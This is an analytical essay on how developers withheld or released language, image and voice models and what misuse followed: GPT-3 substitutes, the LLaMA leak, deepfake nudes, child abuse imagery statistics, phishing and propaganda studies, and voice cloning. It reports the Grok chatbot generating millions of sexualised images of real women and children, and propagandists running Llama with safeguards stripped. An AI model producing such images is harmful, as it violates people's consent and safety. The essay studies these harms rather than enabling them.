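Connor Leahy, the Munich student who had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, founded EleutherAI with other volunteers on the chat service Discord in July 2020. It was the best-known attempt to copy GPT-3, and it began with free Google chips that Leahy could still use. EleutherAI (2021) recounts that a cloud company, CoreWeave, later offered graphics processors in return for thanks, a compressed version of the model and published weights. The volunteers left their first finished models, GPT-Neo, on their hard drives for months because they didn't expect anyone to care. They released the models on 21 March 2021 and were surprised by the attention.

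EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* argued that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed that enlarging a known design worked. Any well-funded organisation could now do the same. EleutherAI also argued that safety researchers needed the weights to study how such models work inside, and it compared API restrictions to security theatre because they cost a large company almost nothing. Although it disputed the case for withholding GPT-3, it accepted withholding in principle and said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a model could do.

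| Model | Parameters | Date | Months after the GPT-3 paper | Who could download it | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | March 2021 | 10 | anyone | better than the smallest hosted version |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | June 2021 | 12 | anyone | about equal to Curie, the second-largest |
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | May 2022 | 23 | approved researchers | about equal to the largest |
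| BLOOM | 176 billion | July 2022 | 26 | anyone, under a licence | similar, not clearly better |

*GPT-3’s free alternative GPT-Neo*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, points out that the largest GPT-3 easily beat GPT-Neo on every test. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, EleutherAI's *GPT-Neo 2.7B* gives scores of 42.7% for GPT-Neo, 40.0% for the full GPT-2 and 35.9% for Ada, the smallest hosted GPT-3. OpenAI was reviewing customers' uses of Ada even though it did worse on this test than GPT-2, which OpenAI had already given away.

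GPT-J was a more serious substitute. In *The scaling will continue until performance saturates*, Clark (2021) reported that it roughly matched Curie and saw it as a sign that developers' release strategies would increasingly diverge. Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy work during the GPT-2 release, found it "quite mysterious" that Google was supplying some of the computing power.

According to Rethink Priorities, Google's sister company DeepMind had trained Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, by December 2020, but did not release the weights. The first full equivalent of GPT-3 whose weights outsiders could get was OPT-175B, from Facebook's parent company, Meta. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) compared the two models on 16 standard tasks. OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and did worse on a few others, while several small tests gave erratic results for both models. OPT-175B lagged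 somewhat when the prompt included worked examples. Meta let anyone download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters but gave the largest only to researchers who applied. Two months later BigScience, a research community of more than a thousand people, published BLOOM. Its licence lists 13 prohibited kinds of use, according to *BLOOM* (2022), but a licence does little to stop someone who downloads the model anonymously.

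Cost seems to have slowed these projects more than secrecy did. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, and that Meta spent about $6 million on its equivalent two years later. A companion piece, *Publication decisions for large language models*, estimates that publishing OpenAI's training code could have saved Meta only two weeks and EleutherAI two months. EleutherAI had argued that if volunteers with donated computing could build a model like GPT-3, almost anyone could, but its attempt reached only 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of the goal. Every comparable model Rethink Priorities found came from a company with more than $10 million or from a partnership with one.

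By the time these models caught up with the GPT-3 of 2020, OpenAI had improved the hosted version. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a Stanford University study, tested 30 models under the same conditions. An updated GPT-3, text-davinci-002, was the most accurate on all nine question-answering tests, and no open model made the top three on six of them. It solved 35% of a set of school mathematics problems, and a related model trained on computer code solved 52%, while no other model solved more than 16%. BLOOM or even GPT-J was probably an adequate substitute for spammers, because writing a sales pitch takes much less reasoning than solving a mathematics problem.

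### The LLaMA leak

Meta again limited access to approved applicants for its next model, LLaMA, and required them to agree to a non-commercial licence. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, published on 24 February 2023, presented the model as a way for researchers without much computing power to study language models. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that somebody posted the files on the forum 4chan on 3 March. Solaiman had called gated downloads technically unreliable only weeks earlier. *Runaway LLaMA* describes users copying the model to GitHub and Hugging Face while Meta sent takedown requests.

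This leak did more than BLOOM to make GPT-3's abilities available to ordinary people. Willison, in *Introducing LLaMA*, quotes Meta's researchers as saying that LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single graphics processor. BLOOM needed a rack of them. By this measure, people waited 33 months after the GPT-3 paper for a practical equivalent they could use without supervision, almost twice as long as they waited for open sign-up to the supervised version.

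Within two weeks, Stanford researchers had turned the smallest LLaMA into Alpaca, a model that follows instructions. They paid OpenAI less than $500 to have one of its hosted models write 52,000 example exchanges, then spent less than $100 on training. Alpaca answered many simple requests about as well as the OpenAI model it imitated. The researchers soon took their public demonstration offline because of its cost and false answers, but they had already published their method, which hobbyists went on to use.

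In a June 2023 letter, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley accused Meta of releasing LLaMA without any meaningful assessment of the risk. They wrote that ChatGPT refused to write a note from a supposed son asking a parent for money, while LLaMA wrote it. The actual uses they could name three months after the release were milder, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder, and they acknowledged that criminals were already using ChatGPT for phishing and fraud. In July, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, and allowed commercial use rather than tightening access.

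### Two chatbots that waited and one that didn't

Google and Anthropic both had capable chatbots before the public had ChatGPT. Google presented LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, in May 2021 but did not let the public talk to it. In August 2022 the company opened only a few narrow demonstrations to people on a waiting list. Google's researchers had written about false, biased and offensive answers, and the company also had a reputation to protect. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, reportedly told staff that Google had to be more conservative than a small start-up because people trusted its answers.

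Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It used Claude for safety research and did not sell it, partly because it did not want to speed up a race between developers. Anthropic appears to have had a model good enough to sell, since in the Stanford comparison a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model that the public could not use was generally second only to text-davinci-002 at answering questions. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-3, Anthropic gave up revenue and publicity by waiting, which makes its stated motive more believable.

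On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT free on the web. The underlying model was only modestly better than what paying developers could already use through the API, but now anyone could use it by typing into a box, and a million people signed up in five days. Almost anyone who wanted fluent text for misuse could now get it elsewhere, so Google and Anthropic could prevent very little of that misuse by further delaying their own releases. Anthropic opened Claude to customers on 14 March 2023. A week later Google opened Bard, a chatbot built on a smaller version of LaMDA.

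Anthropic said it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That reason does not depend on whether society had prepared any defences. A company that had been waiting for show would have done the same, but so would one that sincerely wanted to avoid starting a race, since a competitor had already started it. Google and Anthropic had separately decided to be careful, and OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT undid both decisions. Google opened Bard about 22 months after it announced LaMDA, and Anthropic opened Claude roughly nine to twelve months after training it. ChatGPT gave the public an equivalent sooner, so public access to that level of capability was delayed by about 18 months in LaMDA's case and six to nine months in Claude's.

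### What people did with the models

The misuses that OpenAI feared in 2019, from misleading news to phishing, have all since appeared, though in different proportions from those it expected.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the earliest substantial record, reports that the company stopped hundreds of people or groups who tried to misuse GPT-3 during nearly two years of hosted access. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. It had capped the length of the output because earlier propagandists wrote long articles by hand, but a trial later suggested that the caps hardly affected how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, might be the greater danger.

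These cases complicate EleutherAI's argument against restrictions. The group assumed that the worst 1% of misusers do more than 99% of the damage and would get a model anyway. Most people selling miracle cures by email are not among that 1%, and closing their accounts probably stops some of them. It's much harder to say how much damage that prevents, and OpenAI published no figures for the damage or for how many misusers it missed.

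Propagandists working for states began using the models later. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had closed the accounts of five covert campaigns, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel. They had used its models to write comments and articles, translate them and fix computer code. OpenAI rated each campaign's spread beyond its own accounts on a six-step scale, and none got past the second step. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of influence campaigns' use of its Gemini models, mostly for research, drafting and translation. In April 2025 Anthropic described a firm that sold political influence to several clients and used Claude to decide when each of more than 100 fake accounts should like, share or comment. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

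These reports are good evidence that people misused the models but much weaker evidence of what the misuse achieved, because each company sees only its own customers and would rather report a campaign that failed. State hackers have also used hosted models, and OpenAI (2024) argues that it could disrupt them only because it had kept the models' weights private. But developers have no logs of what people do with models downloaded to their own computers, so threat reports would consist mainly of hosted misuse even if most misusers had switched to downloads.

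The cost of writing text doesn't seem to have been what limited propaganda. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that somebody could use BLOOM to write as much as 1% of everything posted on Twitter for a year, for about $160,000 in computing and $250,000 in wages. Any government could afford that, but it would still need convincing accounts and people who read them.

Machine-written news sites are easier to count. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, listed 49 of them in May 2023 and 1,271 two years later. It includes a site if AI writes much of its content with little human oversight and readers could mistake it for ordinary journalism. Many of these sites exist to make money from advertising. NewsGuard's first list relied on articles containing a chatbot's error messages, which suggests the publishers used hosted chatbots and didn't read the results. NewsGuard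 presumably misses more careful publishers, and part of the increase may come from better searching. The count doesn't show how many people read the sites or believed anything false because of them.

Barracuda, an email security company, worked with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago to study unwanted emails sent between February 2022 and April 2025. They trained a detector on the assumption that people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT's release. By April 2025, it classified 51% of spam as machine-written, compared with 14% of the more targeted emails in which a criminal impersonates an executive or supplier. The machine-written emails had better grammar and a more formal style than the others, but were no more urgent in tone. Spammers seem to have used the models mainly to polish messages they would have sent anyway, so the 51% is not evidence that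 the volume of spam doubled.

### What the experiments found

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a controlled experiment that sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Generic phishing messages got 12% of recipients to click the link, while personalised emails written by human experts got 54%. A program that used hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic to look up each target and write the message also got 54%, and 56% when a person corrected its work. Each group had roughly 25 people, too few to detect a moderate difference between the experts and the program. The gap between personalised and generic messages is large enough to trust, and the program made personalised messages cheap to produce. The experiment did not test whether a criminal could get such emails past spam filters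 or turn clicks into money.

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 Americans for *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They took six real articles from covert foreign campaigns and had the original GPT-3 write articles making the same points. Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the propagandists' claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original article and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's. When a person discarded GPT-3's weaker articles or improved its instructions, its articles were about as persuasive as the originals. The model that OpenAI restricted in 2020 could therefore already write effective propaganda, at least for people whom researchers paid to read it and questioned straight afterwards. In the Stanford tests, large models wrote realistic headlines supporting a given claim but were less consistent at writing text that urged people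 to act.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined a real propaganda campaign, run through a website with ties to Russia that began using OpenAI's models in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey participants found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones. The study is probably the best evidence that a text generator made a propagandist more productive, but it doesn't show whether the extra articles changed the minds of readers outside the survey.

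Newer models can also argue with people in conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and it made a small downloadable version of Llama about as persuasive as a leading hosted model. The more persuasive models also made more false statements. The researchers paid people to take part, and a campaign would also have to find a way to get people to talk to a model.

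Some propagandists have already moved to downloadable models. In September 2025, the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites that had earlier appeared to rely on OpenAI, was running altered versions of Llama 3 on its own machines, with the safeguards removed. The network had added at least 200 websites since March. Closing such a group's OpenAI accounts inconveniences it only while hosted models write noticeably better articles than downloadable ones, and that advantage has largely disappeared for short fake news stories.

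## Image generators: restricted at OpenAI and Google, downloadable elsewhere

In June 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the larger versions of GPT-2, a few programmers withdrew DeepNude, an image generator that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. The full version cost $50. They said they sold a few copies a month until the news site Motherboard wrote about the app on 26 June. They took it down the next day, writing, "The probability that people will misuse it is too high" (quoted in the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*).

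That reason is odd, because the app had no other purpose. In a longer version of the statement, published by The Quint, the makers were franker, saying they expected copies to spread online, "but we don't want to be the ones who sell it".

Copies of DeepNude spread after the app was shut down. A campaign group quoted in *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019) warned straight away that people would keep using it. Poynter (2019) reported that by mid-July the code was still on a popular code-sharing site, and a 27-year-old woman in Singapore had found a fake nude of herself on a sex forum. The deepfake-tracking company Deeptrace later reported that the app's makers had sold the licence to an anonymous buyer for $30,000 on 19 July. Deeptrace, by then renamed Sensity, also studied a Telegram bot that apparently ran on DeepNude's code. By the end of July 2020, the bot's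 users had publicly shared fake nudes of at least 104,852 women.

The withdrawal kept the makers out of the business for about three weeks. It may have deterred some casual buyers who wouldn't go looking for a copy, but nobody measured that. It came too late to keep the program out of circulation, because customers already had it on their own computers.

### DALL-E 2's waiting list

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022. A user typed a description and got four pictures, often realistic. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers. It first gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Everyone else had to join a waiting list.

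As one safeguard, OpenAI filtered the training data, expecting that a model trained on few sexual or violent pictures would be bad at making them. It trained classifiers, programs that sort images into categories, to find such pictures among hundreds of millions. It set them to remove anything doubtful, because it could train the model on more images later but would struggle to undo what the model had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of those removed were harmless.

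They also removed women more often than men. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" only 6% less. OpenAI suspected that the original collection showed women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers had biases of their own. To compensate, it made some of the remaining images count for more in training:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

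The two probabilities come from another classifier, which estimates whether an image came from the full collection or the filtered one. If an image has an 80% chance of coming from the full collection, it probably resembles those the filters removed, so it counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as much. This correction brought the frequencies of both words to within about 1% of their original values.

OpenAI also blocked prompts and uploads that broke its rules against violent, adult and political content, and it asked early users not to share realistic pictures that included faces. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported in May that users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, so fewer than one in 6,600 of the downloaded or shared images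 was a confirmed violation. But these users were hand-picked and could lose their access, so the figure is poor evidence of what the public would have done.

OpenAI then relaxed the rules while adding users. It soon let testers share realistic faces of people who did not exist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*, OpenAI had originally banned sharing realistic faces because it feared fraud with fake pictures of celebrities and politicians, and it relaxed the ban because new safeguards blocked such pictures. On 20 July, the company started inviting a million people from the waiting list and charging for use beyond a free allowance (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). It still rejected uploads with realistic faces and requests for public figures.

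### Google's reasons

Google announced Imagen in May 2022 and a second image generator, Parti, in June, but released neither to the public. Imagen was arguably better than DALL-E 2, scoring 7.27 against 10.39 on a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real photographs (lower is better).

Misuse was only one reason Google held Imagen back. Google Research's *Imagen* also cites the training data, which included LAION-400M, a collection of web images known to contain pornography and racist slurs. The model drew people less well than other subjects, tended to give them lighter skin, and matched professions to Western gender stereotypes. The Parti paper, *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), likewise left work on fairness and bias for later.

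Most of those reasons describe a defective product more than a dangerous one. The difference matters in judging what Google achieved, because a rival's release can make withholding Imagen useless against forgers but doesn't fix Imagen's stereotypes. Google could reasonably keep Imagen closed because of the stereotypes even after withholding it no longer hindered forgers.

### Stable Diffusion

Stability AI, a start-up in London, ended the restriction in practice with Stable Diffusion, an image generator developed by researchers in Munich and at the company Runway. It ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card. More than 10,000 testers used the hosted version, and on 10 August 2022 Stability AI offered the weights to researchers who applied. ActuIA puts the number of these researchers at about 1,000. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Stability AI said a public release would follow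 "soon".

The model leaked before that, and 4chan users made fake pornography of celebrities with it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the incident to 17 August.

| Date in 2022 | Event | Days after DALL-E 2's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | OpenAI announces DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| 20 July | OpenAI begins inviting a million people | 105 |
| 10 August | Stability AI offers weights to approved researchers | 126 |
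| 17 August | 4chan users have the leaked weights | 133 |
| 22 August | Anyone can download Stable Diffusion | 138 |
| 28 September | OpenAI drops its waiting list | 175 |

The public could therefore download a rough equivalent of DALL-E 2 after 138 days, or 133 counting the leak. For Imagen the gap was about three months. The leak embarrassed Stability AI but made the file available at most a few days early, since the company was about to release it publicly.

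Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a licence that made users responsible for lawful and ethical use, and with a filter for unwanted images. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* says that users could readily adjust the filter. They could also turn it off, as Mind Matters' *New Text-to-Art Image Generator Easier to Misuse, Critics Say* (2022) pointed out that week. Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing."

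People disagree about how far OpenAI was to blame for this. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, say that DALL-E 2's safeguards worked very well and that they knew of no clear case in which anyone had used it to make particularly offensive pictures. But OpenAI had also published a paper that described much of its approach and proved that such a model was possible, which made copies easier to fund and build. Its long report on the model's risks barely mentioned copies, although others had already copied GPT-3. Casper and colleagues accept that such generators were probably inevitable, but not that they had to arrive so soon.

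"Copycat" is a little unfair to the Munich researchers, who had presented their own design at a conference that year. Stability AI named DALL-E 2 as one of many influences, along with Imagen, which Google had described publicly but not released. If OpenAI had not published its paper, Stable Diffusion would probably still have appeared, perhaps somewhat later or with less funding.

### How the restricted products opened

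OpenAI dropped DALL-E's waiting list 37 days after Stable Diffusion's public release. It credited better filters and new ways of detecting misuse, and did not mention the competition. Safety improvements and competition could both have played a part. OpenAI had been adding users all summer, and it kept the safeguards when it dropped the list, which a company simply chasing a rival would not have needed to do. In November it let developers build DALL-E into their own products. More than 3 million people were using DALL-E by then, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

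OpenAI loosened some limits in later models. It removed less from the training data for DALL-E 3, released in 2023, partly to reduce the bias against pictures of women. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists refusals by ChatGPT among the safeguards OpenAI added at the same time. In March 2025 OpenAI began to allow pictures of adult public figures, who could ask to be excluded.

Google took longer. It offered a few narrow demonstrations late in 2022 and opened ImageFX, a general image tool built on Imagen's successor, in several countries in February 2024, about 20 months after announcing Imagen. Three weeks later it stopped its chatbot Gemini from drawing people, because an attempt to correct for bias had produced absurd historical scenes, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform. The defects Google had listed in 2022 were evidently real and hard to fix.

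### Sexual images and child abuse

Fake political photographs worried OpenAI most in public, but the best-documented harm has been sexual, and most of its victims are women and girls.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from a 4chan board where people ask strangers for fake sexual pictures. They identified 24,105 such images and videos from late January to early March 2026. Non-celebrities were the targets in 55.8% of them, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Much of the difference arises because the forum in the earlier research allowed only celebrities as targets. The 4chan figure is alarming even without that comparison, and even though the classifier used to separate celebrities from other people was 88% accurate.

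Software that estimates which model made an image attributed just over 42% of the pictures to the Stable Diffusion family. Another downloadable model accounted for about two thirds of the videos. This is fairly direct evidence that people use open-weight models for what OpenAI's filters were meant to prevent.

Child sexual abuse material followed a similar course. Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion* states that people have used the model to create it. In June 2023 David Thiel and colleagues, from Stanford University and the child-protection charity Thorn, reported that realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse files in the online communities they sampled. The share had been rising slowly but steadily since August 2022, when Stable Diffusion was released. The timing is consistent with the release having caused the rise, but a rise from almost nothing in a few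 communities isn't enough to prove it.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, has published the longest series of counts.

| Period | What IWF analysts found |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum, of which they judged 2,978 criminal |
| 2023 | 51 confirmed reports of AI-generated abuse material |
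| 2024 | 245 confirmed reports, containing 7,644 images; 13 AI-generated videos |
| 2025 | 3,440 AI-generated videos |

Confirmed reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material rose almost fivefold in one year. The number of videos, a separate measure, rose from 13 to 3,440 the next year. Better searching may explain part of any increase, but the number of videos grew more than 260-fold, which is too much for that to be the main cause. Some of the images that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found in 2023 showed real victims of past abuse in new scenes, so synthetic images can involve real children.

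### Grok in January 2026

The largest known episode involved a hosted model. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok a photo-editing tool. Anyone on X, a social network the company also owned, could ask Grok to alter a stranger's picture. Grok posted the result in the same public thread, so abusers no longer needed separate software or somewhere else to publish.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute, including 23,000 of children. The group extrapolated from a sample, and its "sexualised" category includes milder pictures than the explicit ones on 4chan.

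Officials reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another two days later. On 26 January, the European Commission opened a formal case against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Britain also rushed to bring into force a law making it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent.

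X responded by limiting the feature to paying subscribers, which critics described as charging for abuse, and then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. The problem continued. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, well after the announcement. Grok had made an image in about 50,000 of them, and in roughly 3% of those it was a sexualised picture of a real person made without consent. About 81% of the targets appeared to be women or girls, and nearly a quarter were private individuals.

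That rate is about 200 times the share of confirmed violations that OpenAI reported for DALL-E 2 in May 2022. The comparison is crude because OpenAI counted every kind of violation that its own systems detected among pictures vetted users had downloaded or shared, while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations with the general public. But the gap is so wide that safeguards and the selection of users probably explain much of it.

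Victims have had trouble getting pictures removed. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier test in which researchers reported sexual images to X. X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual in three weeks, but it quickly took down those reported as copyright violations. The paper also cites a study that found a new American law had not reduced activity on three forums where people make non-consensual sexual images.

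### Openness and substitutes

Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, argued that a few technology companies should not decide who may use a powerful tool. Parmy Olson reported in a Taipei Times column (2022) that Mostaque expected 99% of users to have good intentions and the public to learn to distrust pictures. He thought fake images were coming anyway. Olson agreed that monopolies are poor gatekeepers, but argued that "democratising" AI ought to involve some oversight.

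The 99% figure may well be right, but if the other 1% of the 3 million people using DALL-E in November 2022 had meant harm, that would have been 30,000 people. Public distrust of pictures is also little help to a woman whose classmates or colleagues pass round a fake nude of her, because it humiliates her even if nobody believes it is real.

A stronger argument for openness is that it lets outsiders inspect the training data. In December 2023 Thiel searched LAION-5B, the public dataset that supplied Stable Diffusion's training images. He found 3,226 entries he suspected were child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION, the non-profit that had compiled the dataset, took it offline and published a cleaned version the following year. Nobody outside OpenAI could have searched DALL-E 2's training data in this way. Openness also gave artists and researchers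 a model they could study, adapt and run for free, and the great majority of them harmed nobody.

Inspection could not recall the copies people had already downloaded, though. In November 2022 Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, much as OpenAI had done. Its choices were controversial (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*), and anyone who disliked them could keep the old version. Thiel urged websites to stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safeguards, but Hugging Face's main copy stayed up until August 2024. By comparison, X changed Grok for all its users within two weeks of the first complaints, though imperfectly.

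For people willing to install software, OpenAI's restrictions probably did little more than move the abuse elsewhere after August 2022. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes a trade made up of apps, websites and forums that serves people unwilling to install anything.

The Grok episode suggests that restrictions on hosted services still mattered, even though downloadable models had been available for more than three years. Grok, a hosted service with lax restrictions, produced an estimated 270,000 sexualised images a day, more than 400 times the daily number that Cui and colleagues found on 4chan. Novelty explains some of that volume, some of the pictures were mild, and 4chan is a small part of the open-weight trade. But many of Grok's users apparently had not gone to the trouble of using a downloadable model and would not have made the pictures if Grok had refused.

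## Voice and video generators that their makers kept back

In November 2016, Adobe demonstrated a program called VoCo at its annual conference. After processing about 20 minutes of someone's speech, VoCo could generate words the person had never said, which an editor could insert into a recording by typing. Adobe never sold it. Commentators worried about forged recordings, but Adobe gave a different reason for not releasing it. When a user of Adobe's forum asked for a launch date, the reply quoted the company as calling VoCo "still a research prototype" with no planned release (LEMMONBCN, 2016, *Adobe VoCo*). It is therefore doubtful that Adobe held VoCo back because it was dangerous.

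Other people built substitutes fairly slowly. In 2017 Lyrebird, a start-up in Montreal, let people copy their own voices. In June 2019, 31 months after Adobe's demonstration, Corentin Jemine, a student at the University of Liège, published code that could imitate anybody from a few seconds of audio, though the results often sounded robotic. Adobe later added voice cloning to its Firefly service to translate the speech in videos. Adobe Research's *The Story of Project Dub Dub Dub* mentions safeguards to stop people using it for deepfakes (convincing fakes of real people).

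### From three seconds of speech

Microsoft described a much better voice cloner, VALL-E, on 5 January 2023. VALL-E handles speech much as GPT-2 handles text. A compression program turns sound into a string of codes. VALL-E takes a written sentence and the codes for a three-second voice sample, and predicts the codes for that sentence in the same voice. The compression program then turns the predicted codes back into sound.

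Microsoft did not release VALL-E, the text-to-speech model it described in 2023. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, the paper that introduced the model, warned that people could misuse it to impersonate someone or fool voice identification. Listeners rated, on a five-point scale, how closely speech matched the original speaker. VALL-E scored 4.38, compared with 4.5 for real recordings and 3.45 for YourTTS, a model that anyone could already download.

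Eighteen days later ElevenLabs, a start-up, opened a voice cloner to the public. Within a week, 4chan users had used it to make fake recordings of celebrities saying vile things, including one of the actress Emma Watson reading from *Mein Kampf*. ElevenLabs acknowledged the misuse on 30 January and restricted cloning to paying customers. Its cheapest plan cost $5 a month.

ElevenLabs recommended at least a minute of audio, so it was not quite equivalent to VALL-E, which needed less. The difference could matter to someone who has only a stranger's voicemail greeting, though it hardly matters to someone faking a president's voice. In the autumn, the company Coqui published XTTS, a downloadable model that, like VALL-E, needed only a few seconds of speech.

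In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, which The Stack reports could work from a two-second sample and clearly outperformed VALL-E. Meta had given approved researchers access to LLaMA that February, but it released neither Voicebox's model nor its code because it feared misuse. Its researchers cited the need to balance openness with responsibility (SiliconANGLE, 2023). ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning for almost five months when Meta announced Voicebox. In December 2023 Meta opened a hosted demonstration of a successor, Audiobox (Meta, 2023), which it had closed by February 2026.

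VALL-E 2 followed in June 2024. In the listening test reported in *VALL-E 2* (2024), cloned voices scored 4.61 for similarity to a sample of the speaker's voice, while real recordings of the same speakers scored 4.13. A clone can score higher because it copies the sample's mood and room noise, which may differ in another real recording. Microsoft called the result "human parity" but limited the claim to two collections of read English speech.

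In July 2026, Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* still described VALL-E 2 as "purely a research project" that the company had no plans to put into a product or open to the public. It also listed impersonation among the risks. Live Science paraphrased this as "too dangerous to release" in the headline of *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'*. *The Independent* had used the same phrase for GPT-2.

Microsoft did not consistently withhold its voice generators. On 25 August 2025 it published VibeVoice, an open-weight model that can imitate up to four speakers in a 90-minute conversation. Eleven days later it removed the code because people were using the model in ways it had not intended, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). The same page still links to the weights of a smaller version. A larger version, Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, was still available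 in August 2026. Removing the code probably inconvenienced some newcomers, but they could still get the model.

### Voice Engine

On 29 March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which copies a voice from a 15-second sample. The company said in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) that it would show the model to selected partners but not release it widely, because imitation was especially risky in an election year. One partner, a hospital group, used a video from a school project to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. Partners had to obtain the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. Before any wide release, OpenAI wanted a way to verify consent and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to copy.

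OpenAI held back only Voice Engine's ability to clone voices. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company first developed the model in late 2022, used it for ChatGPT's spoken replies from September 2023 and sold developers access to six preset voices from that November. Professional actors recorded the samples for these voices. Because OpenAI could earn money from Voice Engine while withholding the dangerous feature, its restraint cost it less than the decision not to sell Claude in 2022 cost Anthropic.

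When OpenAI announced Voice Engine, several start-ups already sold voice cloning (Fortune, 2024). ElevenLabs had done so for 14 months, so withholding Voice Engine could no longer delay public access to voice cloning. If Voice Engine already worked well at the end of 2022, OpenAI's restriction kept the ability from the public for a month or two, until ElevenLabs began selling it.

BGR reported more than a year later that only a short list of partners had access. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access that December, but only for "eligible customers". That restriction was still in place in October 2026, when OpenAI also required a recording of the speaker reading a set sentence of consent, in a voice that matched the sample. Someone could try to forge that recording with another company's voice cloner, but they would also need to get access through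 OpenAI's sales team. Any customer can now create a voice from a written description, as long as they don't request an imitation of a named person.

OpenAI had also urged banks to stop using voices to identify customers. In February 2023, a Motherboard journalist had shown the risk by getting into his own bank account with a clone of his voice made with ElevenLabs. More than two years later, in July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some banks apparently still accepted voice prints.

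### Talking portraits and Sora

In April 2024 Microsoft announced VASA-1, which turns one photograph and a sound recording into a video of that person speaking. *VASA-1* (Xu, Yang et al., 2024) reports that the model could produce 40 frames a second on a desktop computer with a single gaming graphics card, after a delay of 0.17 seconds. That is fast enough for a video call. According to Biometric Update, Microsoft said it would release nothing "until we are certain that the technology will be used responsibly" and in line with regulation.

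Eighteen months later, Microsoft used the technology in a product that removed the main danger. Microsoft's *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits* describes 40 animated faces for its Copilot assistant, and Dataconomy (2025) reports that they run on VASA-1. Microsoft made the faces deliberately unrealistic, and users choose one rather than supplying a photograph. Microsoft first offered them to a limited number of adults in three countries.

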